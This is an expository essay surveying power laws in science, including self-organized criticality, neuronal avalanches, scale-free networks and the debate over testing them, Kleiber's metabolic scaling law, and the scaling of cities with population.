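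On a large grid, the number of grains settles around a steady average. While grains are sparse, avalanches are short and few grains reach the edge, so the pile fills up. When the grid is crowded, avalanches often run to the edge and drain it. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) gives this average as 17/8, or 2.125 grains per site, well below the three that a site can hold without toppling. Once the pile has settled, avalanches range from a single toppling to ones that cross the grid, and their sizes roughly follow a power law.

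This was attractive because a fluid is critical only if an experimenter sets its temperature almost exactly right, whereas a system that tunes itself could be critical anywhere. In 1989 Bak and Kan Chen wrote that "fractals in nature originate from self-organized critical dynamical processes". Fractals are shapes that look similar at different magnifications. Bak and others applied the idea to earthquakes, extinctions, markets and brains. Stress builds up slowly along a fault until one patch slips and adds stress to neighboring patches. A species that dies out may cause others that depend on it to die out too, a bankrupt firm may leave its suppliers unpaid, and a neuron that fires may set off the neurons it connects to.

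Readers interpreted the theory in several different ways. Watkins and colleagues say it has long been known that SOC does not cause all fractals or all power laws. They defend the narrower claim that some natural systems tune themselves to a phase transition, but 28 years after the first paper they found no unambiguous evidence for this except in computer models. Benoit Mandelbrot, who had named fractals, was also unconvinced. He pointed out in 1998 that someone can set a magnet's temperature above or below the critical value, whereas prices have no such parameter and no non-critical state to compare with.

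### Sand, rice and earthquakes

In 1989 Heinrich Jaeger, Chu-heng Liu and Sidney Nagel, at the University of Chicago, looked for a power law in real sand by putting grains in a slowly turning drum and recording the slides. The surface steepened by a few degrees without any grains sliding, and then a large slide ran across all of it. These slides recurred at fairly regular intervals and had a typical size, so their sizes did not follow a power law.

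The reason is that a slope must be steeper to start sliding than to keep sliding, because moving grains carry momentum. The sandpile model leaves out this hysteresis, which also appears in Zeeman's cusp. A group at IBM then built piles by dropping single grains onto a small plate. Small piles produced a broad range of avalanches, but larger piles repeated the cycle of steepening and sliding.

In 1996 Vidar Frette and colleagues at the University of Oslo tested SOC in piles of rice. They fed grains slowly into the gap between two glass plates, filmed the pile and calculated the energy that each avalanche released. These energies followed a power law for long-grained rice, but the avalanches of rounder rice had a typical size. Rounder grains roll and gather speed, while friction stops long ones before they gain much momentum. The team concluded that SOC is less universal than its inventors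 had thought, and depends on how a system loses energy.

The long-grained rice shows that a real pile can organize itself in roughly the way Bak described. The rounder rice is a more serious problem for the theory than a single failure would be, because the sandpile model, unlike the theory of universality classes, doesn't specify which features of a new material matter. An experimenter using the model would have had no reason to check the shape of the grains. Watkins and colleagues proposed that slow driving, interactions with a threshold, and avalanches are together enough for SOC. A slowly fed pile of sand seems to meet all three conditions, which suggests that the list is incomplete, a possibility they allow for.

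Earthquakes fit the theory better. Seismologists have known since the 1940s that earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, and sandpile-like models of faults reproduce a pattern of this kind. The theory also implies that a great earthquake starts the same way as a small one and grows only because neighboring patches of the fault happen to be ready to slip. In 1997 Robert Geller and colleagues cited this when they argued that nobody can predict individual earthquakes. Nobody has reliably predicted one since, but ignorance of underground stresses would explain that equally well.

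### Neuronal avalanches

In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz placed slices of rat cortex on arrays of 60 electrodes. They divided the recordings into intervals of a few milliseconds and counted each unbroken run of active intervals as one avalanche. The number of avalanches fell with size as a power law with an exponent of about 1.5. On average, each active electrode led to activity at about one other electrode in the next interval.

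Both figures match the theory of branching processes. If each active neuron sets off b others on average, an avalanche that begins with one neuron has an expected size of 1 + b + b² + …, which equals 1/(1 − b) when b is less than 1. The expected size is 10 for b = 0.9, 100 for b = 0.99, and infinite at the critical value, b = 1.

The exponent comes from a simple case. Suppose each neuron sets off either two others or none, with equal chances. The number of neurons whose effect is still to come starts at 1 and goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the avalanche ends when that number reaches 0. The chance that it ends after one step is 1/2, after three steps 1/8 and after five steps 1/16. For long avalanches, the chance falls as the number of steps to the power −1.5. Christian Eurich and colleagues had published a neural network model with this exponent in 2002, so the experiment came close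 to confirming an advance prediction.

*Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality* recounts later reports of avalanches in living rats, in monkeys and in human recordings. But Hesse and Gross (2014), in *Self-organized criticality as a fundamental property of neural systems*, found the results from awake animals and humans inconsistent. The inconsistency matters because criticality is supposed to make information processing efficient, and the brain has the most information to process when it is awake.

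Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe raised a more basic objection in 2010. They generated random signals with no critical point, counted each stretch beyond a threshold as an event, and obtained nearly straight lines on logarithmic axes. These data failed stricter statistical tests, as did data from real brain recordings, while data from a simulated network that was critical passed. Applying a threshold to noise may therefore be enough to produce something close to a power law.

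Supporters turned to a more demanding sign of criticality. Near a critical point, avalanche sizes follow a power law with exponent τ, durations follow one with exponent α, and average size grows as duration to the power (α − 1)/(τ − 1). With τ = 1.5 and α = 2 this power is 2, so an avalanche that lasts twice as long is, on average, four times as large. The neuroscientist Keith Hengen said in WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019) that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise" and that this relation was "the only true signature of criticality". But Touboul and Destexhe had obtained the same kind of scaling in 2017 from units that did not interact. In 2021 Mia Morrell, Audrey Sederberg and Ilya Nemenman reproduced several other signs of criticality with simulated neurons whose only connection was a shared response to the same few slowly changing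 signals.

Better evidence comes from disturbing a brain and watching it recover. Hengen's group, in a study led by Zhengyu Ma, recorded from the visual cortex of freely moving rats for nine days. Depriving the rats of vision in one eye pushed the network away from criticality by the group's measure. The network returned within about 48 hours, more than a day before the neurons' firing rates recovered. One would expect such a return if the brain regulates the measured quantity or something closely tied to it, but the study doesn't establish that this quantity is distance from a critical point.

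In *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* (2025), Hengen and the physicist Woodrow Shew reviewed more than 300 studies. They argued that criticality is such a set-point, and that many studies had failed to detect it because of how the data were analyzed. Middlebrooks interviewed both for *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition* (2025), where Shew responded to the old objection that a messy biological system could hardly sit exactly at a mathematical point. He said that a brain has thousands of parameters, and that criticality occupies "a large volume" in the space of all of them.

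Adding parameters doesn't by itself give the set of critical settings a volume. One condition on a thousand parameters leaves a surface of 999 dimensions, and a setting chosen at random will almost never lie on it, just as a random point on the globe will almost never lie on the equator. Irregular networks may supply the volume Shew needs. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2025), in *From reductionism to realism*, point to Griffiths phases, which are whole regions of parameters with critical-like behavior. Shew also gave a simpler and better answer, which is that the benefits of criticality fade gradually, so a brain can get most of them by staying close to it.

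However, the hypothesis is harder to test if the brain only has to be close to criticality. Hengen told Middlebrooks that the brain of a rat pressing a lever for the 25,000th time is not critical, but becomes critical again when the rat walks away. Hengen considers this reasonable, since a practiced movement needs no flexibility. But if both critical and non-critical recordings are compatible with the theory, its proponents need to specify in advance which tasks will produce which, and how near to criticality counts as close. *Defining and measuring proximity to criticality based on univariate time series* describes the existing measures as a "zoo of ad hoc tools" and proposes a formal distance to replace them.

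A single set-point may also be too simple a description of the brain. Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026), in *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and found several overlapping subnetworks at different distances from the critical point. The subnetworks linked to arousal were closest to it. This supports the idea that being nearly critical serves some function, but it counts against one optimum for the whole brain.

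### Networks that grow by preference

In *me and power laws* (2018), the physicist Petter Holme wrote that he suspected scale-free networks, the next major source of power laws, had "borrowed some heat" from SOC. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert examined links between web pages, film actors who had appeared together, and the power grid of the western United States. They reported that in all three networks the share of nodes with k links, or degree k, fell as a power of k, and they called such networks scale-free.

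Barabási and Albert explained the power-law distribution of degree, the number of links a node has, with two rules. The first is growth, in which the network gains one node per step and each new node makes m links to existing nodes. The second is preferential attachment, in which the new node chooses existing nodes with a probability proportional to their degree. A node with ten links is therefore twice as likely to gain the next one as a node with five.

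The exponent follows in a few lines. After t steps, the network has about mt links, and therefore 2mt link ends. A node with k links holds a share k/(2mt) of them, and each step brings m new links, so the node gains k/(2t) links per step on average. A node that arrived at step s with m links then has

k = m√(t/s).

A node has more than k links if it arrived before step tm²/k². One node arrives per step, so the share of nodes with more than k links is m²/k². The share with about k links is the rate at which that share falls as k rises. This rate is 2m²/k³, so the exponent is 3 for any m.

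In a network of 10,000 nodes with m = 2, preferential attachment gives about 100 nodes more than 20 links. Growth alone does not produce such large hubs. If new nodes linked to existing ones uniformly at random, the share of nodes with more than k links would be e^(−(k − m)/m), or about one in 10,000 for k = 20.

Derek de Solla Price had already proposed a version of the rule for scientific citations in 1976. *The structure and function of complex networks* describes the network in his earlier citation data, which had an exponent between 2.5 and 3, as probably the first published scale-free network. An exponent of 3 also does not match most real networks. Barabási himself reports exponents from 2 to 8, and theorists explained the variation by adding to the model the loss of nodes, links between old nodes, and differences in how attractive nodes are.

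In 2000 Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Barabási concluded that the internet would survive random failures but was vulnerable to an attack on its hubs. In their simulations, random failure of 5 percent of nodes barely changed the average distance between the remaining nodes, while removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled it. In the example above, the best-connected 1 percent of nodes hold about 10 percent of all link ends, so deleting them does far more damage than deleting 1 percent at random.

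### The hubs of the internet

Engineers who knew the hardware disagreed. In 2005 John Doyle and colleagues pointed out that a router, which forwards internet traffic, has a limited total capacity, so it can have many slow connections or a few fast ones. Routers in the core of the network need fast connections and therefore have few. Routers with very many connections sit at the edge, where they gather traffic from homes and offices. Destroying one would cut off its own customers but hardly affect anyone else.

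Doyle and colleagues showed that networks with the same list of degrees can have their hubs in the middle or at the edge. The version with central hubs, which preferential attachment tends to produce, would carry far less traffic, because all of it would have to pass through a few overloaded machines. The layout of Abilene, a research network whose operators published its details, resembled the version with hubs at the edge. Doyle and colleagues believed that the internet's serious weaknesses lay in the shared procedures its routers rely on.

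The early maps of the internet were also unreliable. Researchers had drawn them by tracing the paths of test messages from a few computers, and in 2003 Anukool Lakhina and colleagues showed that this method can make a network without hubs appear to have a power law. But Doyle and colleagues' objection would hold even with perfect maps, because the prediction about attacks depended on where the hubs are, and a power law in the degrees doesn't determine that.

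### Testing for a power law

Power laws are hard to tell from some other distributions, even with good data. *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, by Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman, plots three samples of 100 random numbers each, drawn from a power law, an exponential distribution and a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. All three plots look roughly straight on logarithmic axes. Logarithms compress large differences, and the curves differ most at the largest values, where there are too few data points to show their shape.

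Clauset and colleagues recommend a three-step test, which researchers in many fields have adopted since its publication in 2009. The first step is to estimate the exponent. Real data usually follow a power law only above some minimum, so researchers try different minimums and keep the one that gives the closest fit. For n values at or above the minimum, the exponent is 1 plus n divided by the sum of ln(x/minimum). For example, if the values are 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the minimum is 1, the logarithms add up to 4.16, so the estimate is 1 + 4/4.16, or 1.96. With only four values, the standard error is about 0.5.

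The second step is to check whether the power law fits well enough. The researcher measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve, then generates a few thousand artificial samples from that same power law and fits each in the same way. If fewer than a tenth of the artificial samples have a gap as large as the real one, the researcher rejects the power law. Passing the test doesn't establish that the data follow a power law, because a small sample from another distribution may also pass.

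In the last step, the researcher therefore compares the power law with alternatives, calculating how probable the data would be under each alternative and under the power law, and checking whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Often it isn't, and the proper conclusion is that the data are not enough to choose between the two.

Clauset and colleagues applied the test to 24 data sets that others had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the second step. The seven that failed included forest fires, the wealth of the richest Americans, the intensities of Californian earthquakes, and links to web sites, the kind of data with which the study of scale-free networks began. Only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* made a truly convincing case. For nearly all the others, a log-normal remained possible. The choice between a power law and a log-normal can matter a great deal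 when estimating how often an earthquake larger than any on record will occur, because curves that agree over the range of the data can differ enormously beyond it.

### Nearly a thousand networks

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, extended the test to 928 biological, technological, transport, information and social networks. Many of these had more than one set of degrees. A citation network, for instance, has one set for citations received, another for citations made and a third for the total. Broido and Clauset tested each set separately and sorted the networks by how many of their sets passed.

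| Category | Main requirement | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Nearly all sets meet the "strong" requirements | 4% |
| Strong | Also an exponent between 2 and 3, and no alternative fits better | 10% |
| Weak | Also at least 50 nodes in the power-law range | 19% |
| Weakest | The test doesn't reject a power law for at least half the sets | 29% |
| Super-weak | No alternative fits better, for at least half the sets | 46% |
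| Not scale-free | Neither "weakest" nor "super-weak" | 49% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the categories overlap. The log-normal fitted at least as well as the power law in 88 percent of the networks. Of the technological networks, 28 percent reached the "strong" category, but no social network did. Fungal growth patterns, which were unlikely to be scale-free, made up more than a quarter of the collection, but leaving them out raises the share in the top category only from 4 to 5 percent.

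Barabási had replied angrily to an earlier version in March 2018. He objected that the method weights every set of degrees equally. Citations received follow a power law, but journals limit how many references a paper may contain, so a famous scale-free network can fail the test because of its reference counts, which he thought shouldn't matter. He also pointed to the appendix, where Broido and Clauset ran their test on artificial networks grown by preferential attachment. Of these, 38 percent missed even the "weakest" category and none reached the "strongest". About half of the purely random networks, which have no power law, qualified as "weakest".

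These criticisms of the categories are fair, but they can also weaken the case for power laws. If random networks often qualify as "weakest", the 29 percent in that category overstates the evidence for them. van der Hoorn, Voitalov and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence*, showed how much can depend on a threshold. If exactly half the degree sets of every network were scale-free, a rule of "at least 50 percent" would classify every network as scale-free, while "more than 50 percent" would classify none. The published version includes a check on this. When only one set had to pass, 18 percent of networks reached the top category, up from 4 percent but still a minority.

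Barabási mainly argued that nobody should expect a pure power law, because real networks lose nodes and limit the size of hubs. With these effects included, the theory predicts a power law with a cutoff, a stretched exponential or other forms. He compared Broido and Clauset to a student who sees a feather drift down and decides that Newton was wrong about gravity. But a physicist can measure air resistance separately and then predict how the feather will fall. If a network theorist chooses the correction after seeing the degrees, almost any distribution will fit the theory. The power grid illustrates this danger, since it was one of the three original examples in 1999 but Barabási described it in 2018 as not scale-free.

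He also proposed a better test, which is to measure directly whether new links favor well-connected nodes, using records of when each link appeared. Broido and Clauset agree that the evidence for this is strong in scientific citations. This evidence supports a mechanism in one kind of network and doesn't depend on the exact shape of the degree distribution.

Two other replies changed the definition of scale-free. In *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018), Ivan Voitalov and colleagues allowed departures from a power law at low degrees. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), by Matteo Serafino and colleagues, paraphrases their conclusion as being that scale-free networks are "definitely not rare". Serafino and colleagues used a method from the physics of critical points. They took random samples of different numbers of nodes from each network and checked whether the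 samples' degree distributions followed one curve after rescaling, which they did for many networks. They also warned that the standard test can wrongly reject a power law when the data points are not independent, as the degrees of linked nodes often aren't.

Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, traced much of the quarrel to two meanings of "scale-free". Some researchers call a network scale-free if its degrees would approach a power law as it grew without limit, while others use the term to describe the finite network in front of them. Both uses are legitimate, but results proved for the first don't automatically apply to the second. For example, a well-known theorem implies that even a barely contagious disease can spread widely on an infinite scale-free network. In the growth model with m = 2, a standard approximation gives a contagiousness threshold of 1/ln N for N nodes. The threshold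 is 0.11 for 10,000 nodes and still 0.05 for a billion, so it falls far too slowly to be negligible in any real population.

The two sides disagree less about practice than the dispute suggests. Barabási argues that many of the interesting effects require only that degrees be very unequal, and Broido and Clauset accept this for some calculations, including some about epidemics. Most degree distributions are much more unequal than a random network's, but Broido and Clauset refuted the claim that nearly all of them have the same mathematical form.

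### Many causes for one pattern

Even data sets that pass every test for a power law may have only the equation in common, because very different processes can produce it. Newman's review covers many of these processes.

- Growth in proportion to size. Preferential attachment is one example. Udny Yule used the same idea in 1925 to explain why a few genera contain very many species.
- Random walks. The time a coin-tossing gambler takes to lose a first stake of one coin has an exponent of 1.5, like the size of the neuronal avalanches.
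- Division by small numbers. If a number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then 1 divided by it exceeds 10 a tenth of the time and 100 a hundredth of the time.
- Random typing. In 1957 George Miller considered a monkey at a typewriter. With 26 letters and a space bar, each extra letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer, but there are 26 times as many words of that length. Frequency therefore falls almost exactly in inverse proportion to rank, as it does in English.
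- Design. Jean Carlson and Doyle showed in 1999 that someone who places firebreaks to minimize the average loss, knowing where sparks usually fall, produces a forest in which the sizes of fires follow a power law.
- Critical points, whether an experimenter sets the temperature or the system tunes itself.

Word frequency was the one fully convincing power law in the collection of Clauset and colleagues. Miller's monkey produces much the same statistics by hitting keys at random, which is not how people write, so even a convincing power law doesn't establish what process produced it. Similarly, in 2003 Xavier Gabaix and colleagues derived the power law in large stock-price movements from the unequal sizes of investment funds and the way they trade, without invoking a critical state.

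Researchers who want to infer a common cause for power laws in two fields therefore need results that rival mechanisms don't also predict, such as the effect of changing the shape of the grains or covering a rat's eye.

The sizes of extinctions in the fossil record are compatible with a power law with an exponent of about 2, which Bak and others took as a sign that life is in a critical state. If it is, a mass extinction would need no large trigger and could begin with the loss of a single species. In 1996 Newman showed that occasional outside stresses of varying severity would produce the same exponent even if species didn't interact at all. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from the distribution of sizes, but they sometimes can from the rocks, even though no experiment is possible. For example, geologists have found debris from an asteroid impact at the level where the last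 non-avian dinosaurs disappear.

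## Scaling laws for metabolism and cities

A power law can also relate two measurements of the same thing, such as an animal's mass and the energy it uses. In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and the biologists James Brown and Brian Enquist derived a law of this kind from the geometry of blood vessels. West, who later became president of the Santa Fe Institute, went on to look for similar laws in cities and companies.

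### Kleiber's law

Metabolic rate is the energy an organism uses per unit of time. In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber compared the resting rates of 13 species of mammals and concluded that the rate is proportional to body mass raised to the power 3/4. Under this rule, an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another has 1,000 times the metabolic rate and uses a tenth as much energy per gram.

Most physiologists had expected an exponent of 2/3, because a warm-blooded animal loses heat through its surface, and surface area grows as mass to the power 2/3 if shape stays the same. With this exponent, the same increase in mass raises metabolic rate only about 464-fold.

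If the exponent is 3/4, the energy used per gram falls as the fourth root of mass, and the heart rate should fall in the same way. *A Gentle Introduction to Scaling Laws in Biological Systems* (2021) gives heart rates of about 450 beats a minute for a hamster and 30 for an elephant. If the hamster weighs 100 grams and the elephant 5 tonnes, the elephant is 50,000 times as heavy. The fourth root of 50,000 is about 15, which is also the ratio of the heart rates. With an exponent of 2/3, the heart rate would fall as the cube root of mass, by a factor of about 37, and the elephant's would be about 12 beats a minute.

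### The geometry of blood vessels

In *A General Model for the Origin of Allometric Scaling Laws in Biology*, West, Brown and Enquist (1997) explained the exponent by how blood reaches the body's cells. They assumed that the vessels branch to fill the whole body, that capillaries are the same size in every mammal, and that natural selection has minimized the energy needed to pump the blood. They also assumed that metabolic rate is proportional to the number of capillaries, and blood volume to body mass.

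Suppose every vessel splits into eight branches. Each branch must be half as long as the vessel it leaves, just as a cube divides into eight cubes with sides half as long. The energy needed to pump blood determines the branches' width. Each heartbeat sends a pressure wave down the arteries, and a junction where the total cross-section changes wastes energy by reflecting part of the wave. The eight branches should therefore have the same total cross-section as the vessel that feeds them. Since they are half as long, together they hold half as much blood as that vessel.

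Connecting eight copies of this network to a new main vessel gives a larger animal with eight times as many capillaries. The new vessel is twice as long as each old main vessel and has eight times the cross-section, so it holds 16 times as much blood. In a network with many levels, the main vessel holds about half of all the blood, so total blood volume also rises 16-fold, and body mass rises in proportion. Metabolic rate rises 8-fold, like the number of capillaries, and 8 is 16 to the power 3/4.

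The exponent does not depend on the number of branches. If each vessel splits into n branches, the ratio of a branch's length to its parent's is γ = n^(−1/3) and the ratio of their radii is β = n^(−1/2), so the exponent is −log n / log(γβ²) = 1/(1/3 + 1) = 3/4.

Dodds, Rothman and Weitz, in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, accepted that such a network gives an exponent of 3/4, but they did not accept that minimizing the energy needed to pump blood produces such a network. When they worked through the equations for pulsing blood, they got a negative thickness for the vessel walls, and reasonable corrections led to an exponent of 6/7. They also doubted that the number of capillaries determines the resting rate, because a resting animal doesn't use all its capillaries at once.

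In *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008) showed that the model gives exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large network. In the smallest vessels, viscosity damps the pulse, and pumping blood takes the least energy if the total cross-section grows at each junction. Every level then holds about the same amount of blood, which pushes the exponent toward 1. These vessels make up a larger share of the network in small mammals, so metabolic rate should rise more steeply with mass among small mammals than among large ones. Over the full range of mammals, the model predicts an average exponent of about 0.81.

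### Two-thirds, three-quarters or a curve?

In 2001 Dodds and colleagues reanalyzed the data behind the law. Among 357 species of mammals lighter than 10 kg, they found an exponent of 0.668, close to 2/3. It rose to 0.710 when they included 34 heavier species, and the full set was incompatible with both 2/3 and 3/4. For 398 species of birds, the exponent was 0.664. They also found that for 32 of the 67 mammals in an influential 1945 collection, the compiler had mostly calculated the figures from earlier formulas instead of measuring them.

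White and Seymour (2003), in *Mammalian basal metabolic rate is proportional to body mass(2/3)*, found an exponent of 2/3 across 619 species after allowing for body temperature, digestion and evolutionary relationships. Digestion raises metabolic rate, and cattle and other large plant-eaters may still be digesting days after their last meal. Such animals made up almost a third of Kleiber's sample but are only about 5 percent of mammal species.

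West, Brown and Enquist replied with several colleagues in *The predominance of quarter-power scaling in biology* (Savage, Gillooly and colleagues, 2004). They assembled data on 626 mammals and found an exponent of 0.712, which again fitted neither 2/3 nor 3/4. But 477 of the species weighed less than 1 kg. When the team averaged the species within each of 52 size classes and counted every class equally, the exponent rose to 0.737, with a 95 percent range that included 3/4 and excluded 2/3. They also argued that resting metabolism is hard to measure and not very relevant to life in the wild, and that heart and breathing rates support quarter-power scaling.

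In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues offered a good explanation for the disagreement. They analyzed more than 600 species of mammals and found that the data follow a curve on logarithmic axes, even after accounting for body temperature. *Scaling up the curvature of mammalian metabolism* describes the curve as convex, meaning its slope increases with mass. A sample dominated by small mammals therefore gives an exponent near 2/3, and giving more weight to large mammals moves it toward 3/4. The curve is also a problem for the original network model, which predicts that the slope decreases with mass. Kolokotrones and colleagues suggested changes to the model that could reverse this prediction.

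The law fits other organisms less well than it fits animals. Brown himself co-wrote a 2010 study, led by John DeLong, that found different patterns in the major groups of organisms. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, metabolic rate rises faster than mass in bacteria and other prokaryotes, in proportion to mass in protists, which are mostly single-celled, and more slowly than mass in animals. The result for bacteria is the least certain. *Life's Energy and Information* points out that researchers usually measure metabolism per gram of bacteria without measuring cell size, and that the study relied on cell sizes from other sources. But no plausible correction would make a single exponent of 3/4 fit all life.

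### Other explanations for the metabolic curve

A mixture of tissues can also produce a slope that rises with body mass. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, divided the body into parts whose energy use grows at different rates. The brain and the linings of the skin and gut grow more slowly than body mass, while muscle grows roughly in proportion to it. If one part of the metabolic rate varies as mass to the power 2/3 and another as mass itself, the combined slope is near 2/3 in small animals, where the first part is larger, and approaches 1 in large ones. It is about 0.83 where the two parts are equal. This explanation does not assume a universal network, but it leaves open why each tissue grows as it does.

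Many biologists have stopped looking for a single exponent. Glazier (2022), in *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, cites hundreds of studies in which the exponent varies systematically, and attributes the variation to several mechanisms that operate within physical limits. *Metabolic Scaling in Birds and Mammals* finds no single design principle for all vertebrates, and reports exponents above 3/4 for fish, amphibians and reptiles. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* calls the relation between metabolism and size well characterized but "arguably, never explained".

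In 2026, *Differences in extinction selectivity and their relationship to functional traits*, a study of fossil mollusks, still reported no clear consensus on the exponent. Its calculations needed a value, and earlier work supports a typical exponent near 3/4 in clams and snails. Ecologists also still use the theory as a template for models. *Integrating metabolic scaling and coexistence theories* (2025) uses equations for the effects of body size and temperature to study how species coexist. The theory's usefulness there depends on estimates for the species being studied, so the exponent doesn't have to be universal.

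### Scaling in cities

In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, West and colleagues reported power laws for cities. They fitted Y = cPᵝ, where P is population, Y is a total such as wages or road surface, and c is a constant. The exponent β was mostly above 1 for economic and social totals and below 1 for infrastructure. Individual exponents varied, although people often summarize them as 1.15 and 0.85. In American metropolitan areas the exponent was 1.12 for wages and 1.27 for patents, while in German cities it was 0.87 for electrical cable and 0.83 for road surface. *Urban Scaling and Effects of Municipal Boundaries* (2022) gives about 1.15 for the economic output of Dutch cities.

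The table compares a city with one half its size.

| Quantity | Exponent | Ratio of totals | Difference per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 1.27 | 2.41 | +21% |
| Output of Dutch cities | 1.15 | 2.22 | +11% |
| Wages | 1.12 | 2.17 | +9% |
| Household water use | 1.00 | 2.00 | none |
| Typical infrastructure | 0.85 | 1.80 | −10% |

Bettencourt proposed a mechanism for urban scaling in 2013. People in a city benefit from meeting one another, and the number of people within reach is proportional to the density, P/A, where P is the city's population and A is its area. The cost of crossing the city is proportional to its width, √A. If the benefit and the cost stay in balance as cities grow, P/A is proportional to √A, so A is proportional to P^(2/3).

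The average distance between neighbors is √(A/P). If each resident needs about that length of street or cable, the network's total length varies as P√(A/P) = √(AP), or P^(5/6). People meet on this network, so the number each person meets is proportional to P divided by its length. Total encounters, and with them wages and inventions, then vary as P × P/P^(5/6) = P^(7/6). The predicted exponents are about 0.83 and 1.17.

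These figures are close to the ones from 2007, but the theory came after the data. Recent estimates of the exponents for American wages and output are 1.12 to 1.13, with margins of error that exclude the predicted 1.17. In 2014, Scott Ortman and colleagues tested the theory on pre-Hispanic settlements in the Basin of Mexico. The exponent relating settled area to population fell between 2/3 and 5/6, the range they had derived. This is impressive for a theory of modern cities, although archaeologists had estimated those populations partly from settled area.

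### Totals, boundaries and scatter

Bettencourt and West claimed that size largely determines what a city is like, while "history, geography and design have secondary roles". Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, tested this on the economic output of 366 American metropolitan areas. A power law with an exponent of 1.12 accounted for 96 percent of the variation in total output (on a logarithmic scale). But total output is output per person multiplied by population, so population would account for 94 percent of the variation even if output per person had nothing to do with size.

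The same power law explained only 24 percent of the variation in output per person. Its typical error was 26 percent, compared with 30 percent for assuming every city has the same output per person. A logarithmic curve and one that levels off in large cities fitted about as well as the power law, so the data couldn't show that the relationship was a power law.

Shalizi also suggested that large cities have higher output because specialists concentrate there. A surgeon, for example, needs years of training and many potential patients, so surgeons gather in large cities, and the people who train them gather in even larger ones. He used the shares of four specialist sectors, including finance and professional services, to predict output per person in the 133 areas with complete data. Once the model included those shares, population made no detectable difference to predicted output per person.

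*The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) defends scaling by arguing that large cities have their specialists because they are large, so explaining wages by a city's mix of industries is redundant. This is a good reply to the claim that size has no effect, because holding the industries constant removes one of the ways size could affect wages. But it doesn't show that frequent encounters are the cause, or that the relation between size and wages is a power law.

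The results also depend on how a city's boundary is drawn. Arcaute and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, mapped the cities of England and Wales in thousands of ways, varying the thresholds for population density and commuting. Most quantities grew in proportion to population whichever map they used. In France, manufacturing jobs grow faster than population if a city is defined as its continuous built-up area, but more slowly if it includes the surrounding commuter zone. *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws* (2015) explains that centers and suburbs differ in their people and buildings, so adding suburbs changes a city's makeup as well as its size.

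Even with fixed boundaries, a researcher has to decide how to treat the scatter around the line. An ordinary fit on logarithmic axes gives a small town as much weight as New York, while a model that treats each patent or job as a separate event gives large cities more weight. In *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016), Leitão, Miotto and colleagues compared five models on 15 data sets and found that the choice of model often determined whether the exponent differed from 1. *Tomography of scaling* (2019) compared cities in pairs instead of relying on a single fit. The comparisons supported the standard result in some cases, but in others no single exponent described the data.

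### One city over time

The exponents above come from cross-sectional data, which compare many cities at one date. Predicting what will happen to wages if a city doubles in size requires longitudinal data, which follow one city over time. The two kinds of data give the same exponents only if a small city that grows comes to resemble today's large ones.

Depersin and Barthelemy (2017), in *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities*, checked this for traffic delays in 101 American cities from 1982 to 2014. When they pooled all cities and years, delay rose with the number of car commuters with an exponent of 1.36. Only 31 cities followed a power law individually. Their exponents averaged 2.46, and only two were below 1.5. In about 40 percent of the cities, the relation between delay and commuters changed abruptly. In Albuquerque, for example, delay per commuter rose at first and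 then fell while the number of commuters kept growing. Two cities with the same number of commuters could therefore have different delays, and those delays could change differently over time.

*Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) extended the comparison to wages and land. Across 363 American metropolitan areas, the exponent for total wages was 1.13 in 2006 and stayed stable from 1969 to 2015. Within individual areas, it averaged between 4 and 5. In a separate sample of 19 cities, built-up area grew roughly in proportion to population within each city, while comparing the cities at one date gave an exponent of only 0.5 to 0.7. One reason is that many cities become denser or less dense at different times, so a comparison at one date mixes cities at different stages.

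A city can have an exponent of 4 or 5 without growth having a huge effect on wages, as Bettencourt and colleagues had explained in 2020. Suppose wages per person rise by 3.5 percent a year everywhere, for reasons unrelated to city size, and a city's population grows by 1 percent a year. If the effect of size is exactly the cross-sectional 1.13, the city's own exponent will be 1.13 + 3.5/1, or about 4.6, and it would be larger if the population grew more slowly.

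A fair test therefore has to remove the national trend. Fabiano Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2020 for more than 5,000 Brazilian cities. With the trend removed, the exponents for economic output within individual cities clustered around the cross-sectional exponent, but those for the length of water pipes did not. Marquis and Barthelemy object that removing the trend also removes part of each city's real history. The correction is reasonable for estimating the effect of city size, but the mayor needs to forecast actual wages, which also requires forecasting the national trend and knowing something about how the city has developed.

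### Organisms, cities and companies

West wanted to explain much more than blood vessels. West and Brown (2005) worked towards a "unifying theory of biological structure" in *The origin of allometric scaling laws in biology from genomes to ecosystems*. West (2014) called for "A Grand Unified Theory of Complexity" in *The Theory of Everything*, and in his later book *Scale* he promised universal laws for organisms, cities, economies and companies. He didn't expect exact forecasts, and suggested in another essay that a theory might give the probability of a financial crash in the next few years, but not its date.

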